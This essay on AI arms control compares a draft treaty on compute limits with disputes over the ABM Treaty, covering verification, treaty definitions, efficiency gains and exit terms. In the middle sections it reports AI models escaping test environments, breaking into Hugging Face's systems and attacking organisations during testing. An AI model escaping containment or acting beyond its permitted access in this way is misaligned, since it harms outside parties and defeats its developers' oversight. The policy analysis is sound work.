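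One of sceptics' three main objections is that software keeps improving. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a run that now needs 100,000 chips for 29 days would need about 400 of the same chips for the same time. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink this way. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller sites, until even ordinary consumer computers became a concern. For this reason, the draft also bans research that makes training more efficient, but governments would have to check that ban mostly by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers.

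Dispersal is another problem, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, and China is building its own chip industry. Control at the source is possible because chip manufacturing is concentrated, but Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the missing mechanisms. The last objection is secrecy, since an inspector with full access to a data centre might learn about a country's leading companies and its armed forces, whereas an inspector at a nuclear plant learns mainly about nuclear technology.

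The nuclear comparison therefore works fairly well for locating and counting large stocks of chips, and governments could start on that with methods they already have. It is much weaker for showing what the chips have done, and it gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. It also suits a promise to declare training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which is closer to the case Daley considers, better than a worldwide ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would require much more from inspectors.

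### Which lessons of Krasnoyarsk carry over

The most useful lesson is to base rules on features that the other side can observe. The ABM Treaty's exception for space-tracking radars depended on their purpose, and the Soviet Union used it as a cover story. The draft treaty has a similar exception, under which its technical body may authorise training runs above the limit for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An important safeguard is that the operator would need permission in advance and the United States or China could veto it, whereas the Soviet Union decided for itself how to classify its radar. Even so, inspectors would have to confirm that a large "medical" run was medical. The two countries have a poor record with rules of this kind. In 2015 they promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies.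 ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes that pledge as a failure and notes that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. Limits on the number of chips at a site, or on the connections between them, would leave less room for dispute.

In an AI agreement, though, "observable" would usually mean observable from inside the building. A data centre's orientation, unlike a radar's, is irrelevant, and its location matters only because inspectors have to reach it. The parties would have to agree in advance to let inspectors in, which the ABM Treaty never required.

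An agreed remedy for a misplaced facility, which the ABM Treaty lacked, would also help. For an undeclared data centre, an AI agreement could apply Nitze and Timbie's two tests, which require a remedy to end the illegal capability and restore the other side's warning time. Switching the data centre off would end the capability only temporarily, because the owner could switch it on again within hours. Moving the chips to a monitored site would do more to restore warning time.

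Under the draft agreement, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance that a site is complying, the operator must switch off the chips, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, whereas the Krasnoyarsk radar stayed up for as long as the two sides disagreed. But each member of the executive council can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could apparently block an order against itself.

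Demolishing a data centre would not fully remedy a violation. The Krasnoyarsk radar never operated, and the Soviet Union kept nothing of military value from it after dismantling it. Once a data centre has finished a banned training run, its owner has a model that can be copied and run elsewhere. The draft lists more monitoring, the surrender of hardware and sanctions among the possible penalties, but does not mention deleting the model. Even if it did, inspectors could not be sure that the owner had kept no copy. An AI agreement would therefore depend much more than the ABM Treaty did on catching violations before they were complete.

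## Rereading and leaving an AI agreement

Inspectors can stop a banned training run in time only if both governments agree on what counts as training. In 1985 the Reagan administration needed only Sofaer's rereading of one definition, in Article II, to claim a right to test lasers in orbit. An AI agreement would be more exposed to this kind of rereading, because AI methods change faster than missile defences did and people in the field use its main terms loosely.

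### Four terms with two readings

The readings in this table are illustrations modelled on the 1985 dispute. Governments have not adopted them, although European officials and lawyers already disagree about "research" in a similar way.

| Term | Strict reading | Loose reading | What the loose reading would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | All computing that goes into changing a model | Only the first large run on general data | Unlimited improvement of models that already exist |
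| Frontier model | Any model close to the most capable in existence | Only models that a company offers to customers | A stronger model for a company's or an army's own use |
| Research | Work with a purely scientific purpose | Everything a company does before release | Building and testing any model, however dangerous |
| Human control | A person approves each use of force | A person starts the system and can stop it | A weapon that picks its own targets for hours after launch |

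The dispute over "training" would probably start with reinforcement learning. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text and other data, called pre-training, and then improve it in further rounds, called post-training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts many problems and software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. If a treaty limited "training" without defining it, a government could argue that the negotiators meant only pre-training.

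The draft treaty on superintelligence closes that gap. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and name reinforcement learning as an example. They set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, a tenth of the limit for new models. The post-training limit also covers models that existed before the treaty, so a developer could not keep improving an old model on a large scale.

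The draft's wording still leaves room for dispute about which computation counts toward the limit. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²² FLOP on adjusting a model and 4 × 10²³ on generating the attempts it learns from. The run is legal if only the adjustments count, but the total is nearly five times the limit if the attempts count too. The phrase "any computational process" seems to include the attempts, but a government could argue that generating them is inference, which the draft permits.

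The draft also limits each run without defining where one run ends and the next begins. Five runs of 8 × 10²² FLOP would each be legal, but together they would use 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train the same model. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every run above 10²² FLOP, so either side could refuse the third or fourth in a series. This is a real protection, but inspectors would have to decide case by case what the treaty counts as a single run.

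"Frontier model" is a worse term for a treaty because it usually means the best models of the moment, and outsiders may not know which models those are. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. A treaty limited to models on sale would not have covered that model.

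### The European dispute over research

The Hugging Face break-in also started the first serious dispute over the research exemption in the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act, found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

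Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, concludes that the exemption covers both pre-training and post-training before any deployment. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

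A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. By December, Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, and that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This second argument is harder to reconcile with the exemption in Article 2(8), because it would place duties on work inside the laboratory, whereas the official's argument keeps the exemption in place until a model escapes.

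The Act's text supports the companies on testing but is less clear about models that a company's own staff use every day. Andrš argues that such models may fall under the Act even if the company never releases them. The Act's introductory text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also excludes models put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A company that used an internal model to write code for its products would have trouble qualifying for that exclusion.

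The exemption may also be too narrow for some of the people it was meant to protect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish their models online alongside their papers may be liable under the Act.

The EU has a regulator that can act on its own interpretation of the law and courts that can overrule the regulator, so companies will probably find out what a disputed rule means. The United States and the Soviet Union had neither, and argued about Article II of the ABM Treaty for eight years. An American-Chinese agreement would lack both too, unless the two governments created some authority to interpret it.

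"Research" would be just as hard to define in the draft treaty, which bans work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train but encourages work on specific applications such as drug discovery. If a team found a cheaper way to train a drug-discovery model, the same method might work for any model, and the team's government could still call the work medical.

### What Washington and Beijing mean by human control

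In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly at the White House in September 2026. Lonergan (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of that discussion in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* The Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", while the American account announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence (SI)" and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents".

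The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

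These statements differ in scope. The 2024 one covers a single decision, Bessent's covers military decisions, and China's covers all AI. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who spends a minute approving a hundred targets that software has chosen is involved in the decision, but probably did not control it. The word "SI" could cause trouble too, since a government that did not want to report an accident could say that the system was not superintelligent.

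The ABM negotiations suggest how such an understanding might fail, though the comparison is an inference. Fourteen years after Karpov gave an oral assurance about future components, American officials disputed what he had meant, even though his assurance explained a written clause. No written clause supports Bessent's account, so a later government in either country could deny the agreement or redefine it.

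This vagueness does little harm for now, because neither government has accepted a limit it could evade. Lonergan points out that the September arrangements have no verification or enforcement, and prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The vagueness would become dangerous if negotiators later copied "human control" into a binding treaty without defining it.

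### Defining by technology, function or number

A definition that names a technology is easy to apply until somebody invents a substitute. Scher and colleagues warn that a treaty limited to machine learning might encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI that it doesn't cover. They therefore define AI by what it does, and concede that this definition may also cover spellcheckers.

Functional definitions are better at covering new inventions. The functional definition in Article II was the main textual reason to think the ABM Treaty covered lasers. But a function can be very hard to test. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", an ability no inspector could check by experiment. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

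Definitions based on less dramatic functions also leave much room for dispute. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", as quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The Commission's guidelines add a computing threshold, but Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) advises that a model above the threshold still needs a case-by-case assessment of its capabilities.

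Suppose a treaty banned any model that "can do the work of a skilled AI researcher". Testers find that one model completes 70 per cent of day-long research tasks and 20 per cent of month-long ones. The rival government would cite the first figure as evidence of a violation, and the owner would cite the second in its defence. A year later, better prompting lets the model complete half of the month-long tasks, so it may now be illegal even though nobody has retrained it. The Pentagon faced similar questions when it reviewed its own Zenith Star laser, and it answered them in its own favour.

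A numerical limit avoids most of this. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computing instead. The EU combines the two approaches. A developer can contest the presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains. This works because the EU has an authority that both sides must obey. Two rival powers would have no such authority, so their agreement would have to rely more on the number.

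Experience with nuclear weapons gives some support for settling these details early. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". It also separates two tasks that writers on AI often confuse. The IAEA checks that a country has not diverted civilian nuclear material, while arms control partners check each other's conduct against agreed limits.

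This distinction matters for drafting, although applying it to AI terms is an inference. A national regulator with access to a company's records could enforce a fairly subtle definition of "training", but a rival government would need one it could apply to the evidence its inspectors were allowed to see. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, so good definitions would make an agreement easier to run but would not make governments want one.

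### How a fixed limit ages

Numbers have their own weakness, because training keeps getting more efficient. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others, a run of fixed size becomes three times as effective every year:

effective size after *t* years = actual size × 3ᵗ

The table applies this to the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Years after the limit starts | What a run at the limit is worth, measured by the original methods (FLOP) | Computing needed to match a run at the original limit (FLOP) |
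|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At first, no one could train a new model that good under the limit, but after about fifteen months it would be possible.

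The last column matters more because runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval or monitoring under the draft. After a little over four years, a run of that size would produce a model as capable as those the draft originally banned, and 16 H100 chips could complete it in about a week. This could happen without anyone breaking or reinterpreting the treaty. Nitze raised the same worry in 1971 about the limit of 100 interceptors.

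The table shows what would happen if the draft's ban on efficiency research failed completely. Partial success would slow the decline, but efficiency could also improve more than threefold a year. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. AI companies also report that their systems now do much of the companies' research and development. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the unmonitored runs would catch up with the original limit in two years.

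### Safeguards and the ABM record

Several safeguards might keep an AI agreement's terms from drifting or being reinterpreted. Scher and colleagues cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent for satellite monitoring but do not test their clauses against the disputes over the treaty, so the comparisons here are inferences.

A joint negotiating record, signed with the treaty and containing worked examples, would have made Sofaer's argument much harder to make than each side's private notes did. A similar record for an AI agreement could state whether five linked post-training runs count as one. The draft agreement leaves many details to later annexes but does not provide for such a record. Secrecy would limit the record's value, because AI companies would be as reluctant to describe their newest training methods as Nixon was to let his negotiators discuss lasers.

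The Standing Consultative Commission took about five years to define "ABM mode". The draft AI agreement's standing technical body could act faster. If waiting would create a security risk, its director-general could immediately change the computing limits or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

This is a clear improvement, since a temporary rule is better than none while the two governments argue. But either country could let a stricter limit expire, and the draft does not specify whether the director-general could then issue it again. It also does not clearly distinguish a technical change, which the body can propose, from a "fundamental" revision, which needs a formal amendment, so a government that disliked a new limit could argue that it was fundamental.

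**Scheduled updates.** The draft calls for a review conference every three years. At the estimated rate, training would become 27 times as efficient between conferences. If the limit fell automatically each year unless both governments agreed to keep it unchanged, a veto would no longer favor the side that prefers delay. The technical body could set the pace from its own tests of newly trained models, which the draft already allows. But a falling limit would bring ever smaller computers under control, and governments might abandon the schedule when it began to affect universities and small firms.

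The 1997 agreements on theatre defences never took effect, partly because five countries had to ratify them. The draft would make amendments faster by putting them into effect as soon as the executive council agreed. Other countries could recommend amendments but not block them, and the clause requires no vote in any legislature. The American Senate, which fought Clinton over a list of successor states, would be unlikely to accept that.

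**Legislative conditions.** The Senate could attach a condition like the one it placed on the INF Treaty, requiring presidents to keep to the interpretation it was given when it approved the agreement. But it could do so only if the president submitted the agreement for its approval, and China's legislature has no comparable independence. Congress would also have less leverage through funding. The Nunn-Levin amendment worked because the Pentagon needed public money for its tests, whereas private companies pay for most large AI training, so Congress would have to regulate them directly.

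These safeguards matter more because of how the draft treats violations. If consultation failed, either the United States or China could block a ruling. Another article lets any country with credible evidence of a banned project take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. A contested definition in the ABM disputes led to complaints, delays and lost trust, but under this draft a disagreement over how to count reinforcement learning could become one government's reason for an attack.

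### Stricter exit terms and the case for easy ones

The draft's withdrawal clause repeats the ABM Treaty's language about extraordinary events and supreme interests. It requires twelve months' notice instead of six, but a departing country would not have to describe the events. The United States had to describe them in 2001, which gave critics of Bush's decision something specific to challenge. Drafters could easily restore that requirement.

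The other terms are much harsher. During the notice period, the departing country would have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places approved by the executive council, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge finding little precedent for this. They also mention stronger measures they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

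These terms might deter a small country, but they probably wouldn't hold the United States or China. Either would have to give up hardware its economy depended on, just after deciding that its supreme interests required it to leave. If it refused, other countries could enforce the clause only by confronting a nuclear power. Even North Korea, a much weaker state, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

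Harsh exit terms could also stop governments from signing. A government unsure how AI will develop has good reason to want the option to leave. If it expected to lose its chips on leaving, it might hide some of them before it joined. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years with an easy exit, and survived the Krasnoyarsk dispute.

Vague wording can help governments reach agreement in the same way. If the Americans had insisted on more precise wording than Agreed Statement D, there might have been no treaty in 1972. Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument. They suggest that governments could start with joint declarations and advance notice of large training runs, and adopt binding limits later.

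Flexibility suits those early steps, since a country that misreads a promise to share information does limited damage, but it is riskier for a ban on training. A large data centre could complete a banned training run within a month, so twelve months' notice of withdrawal would protect other countries only if inspectors stayed on site throughout. A departing power would probably accept inspectors more readily than it would hand over its chips.
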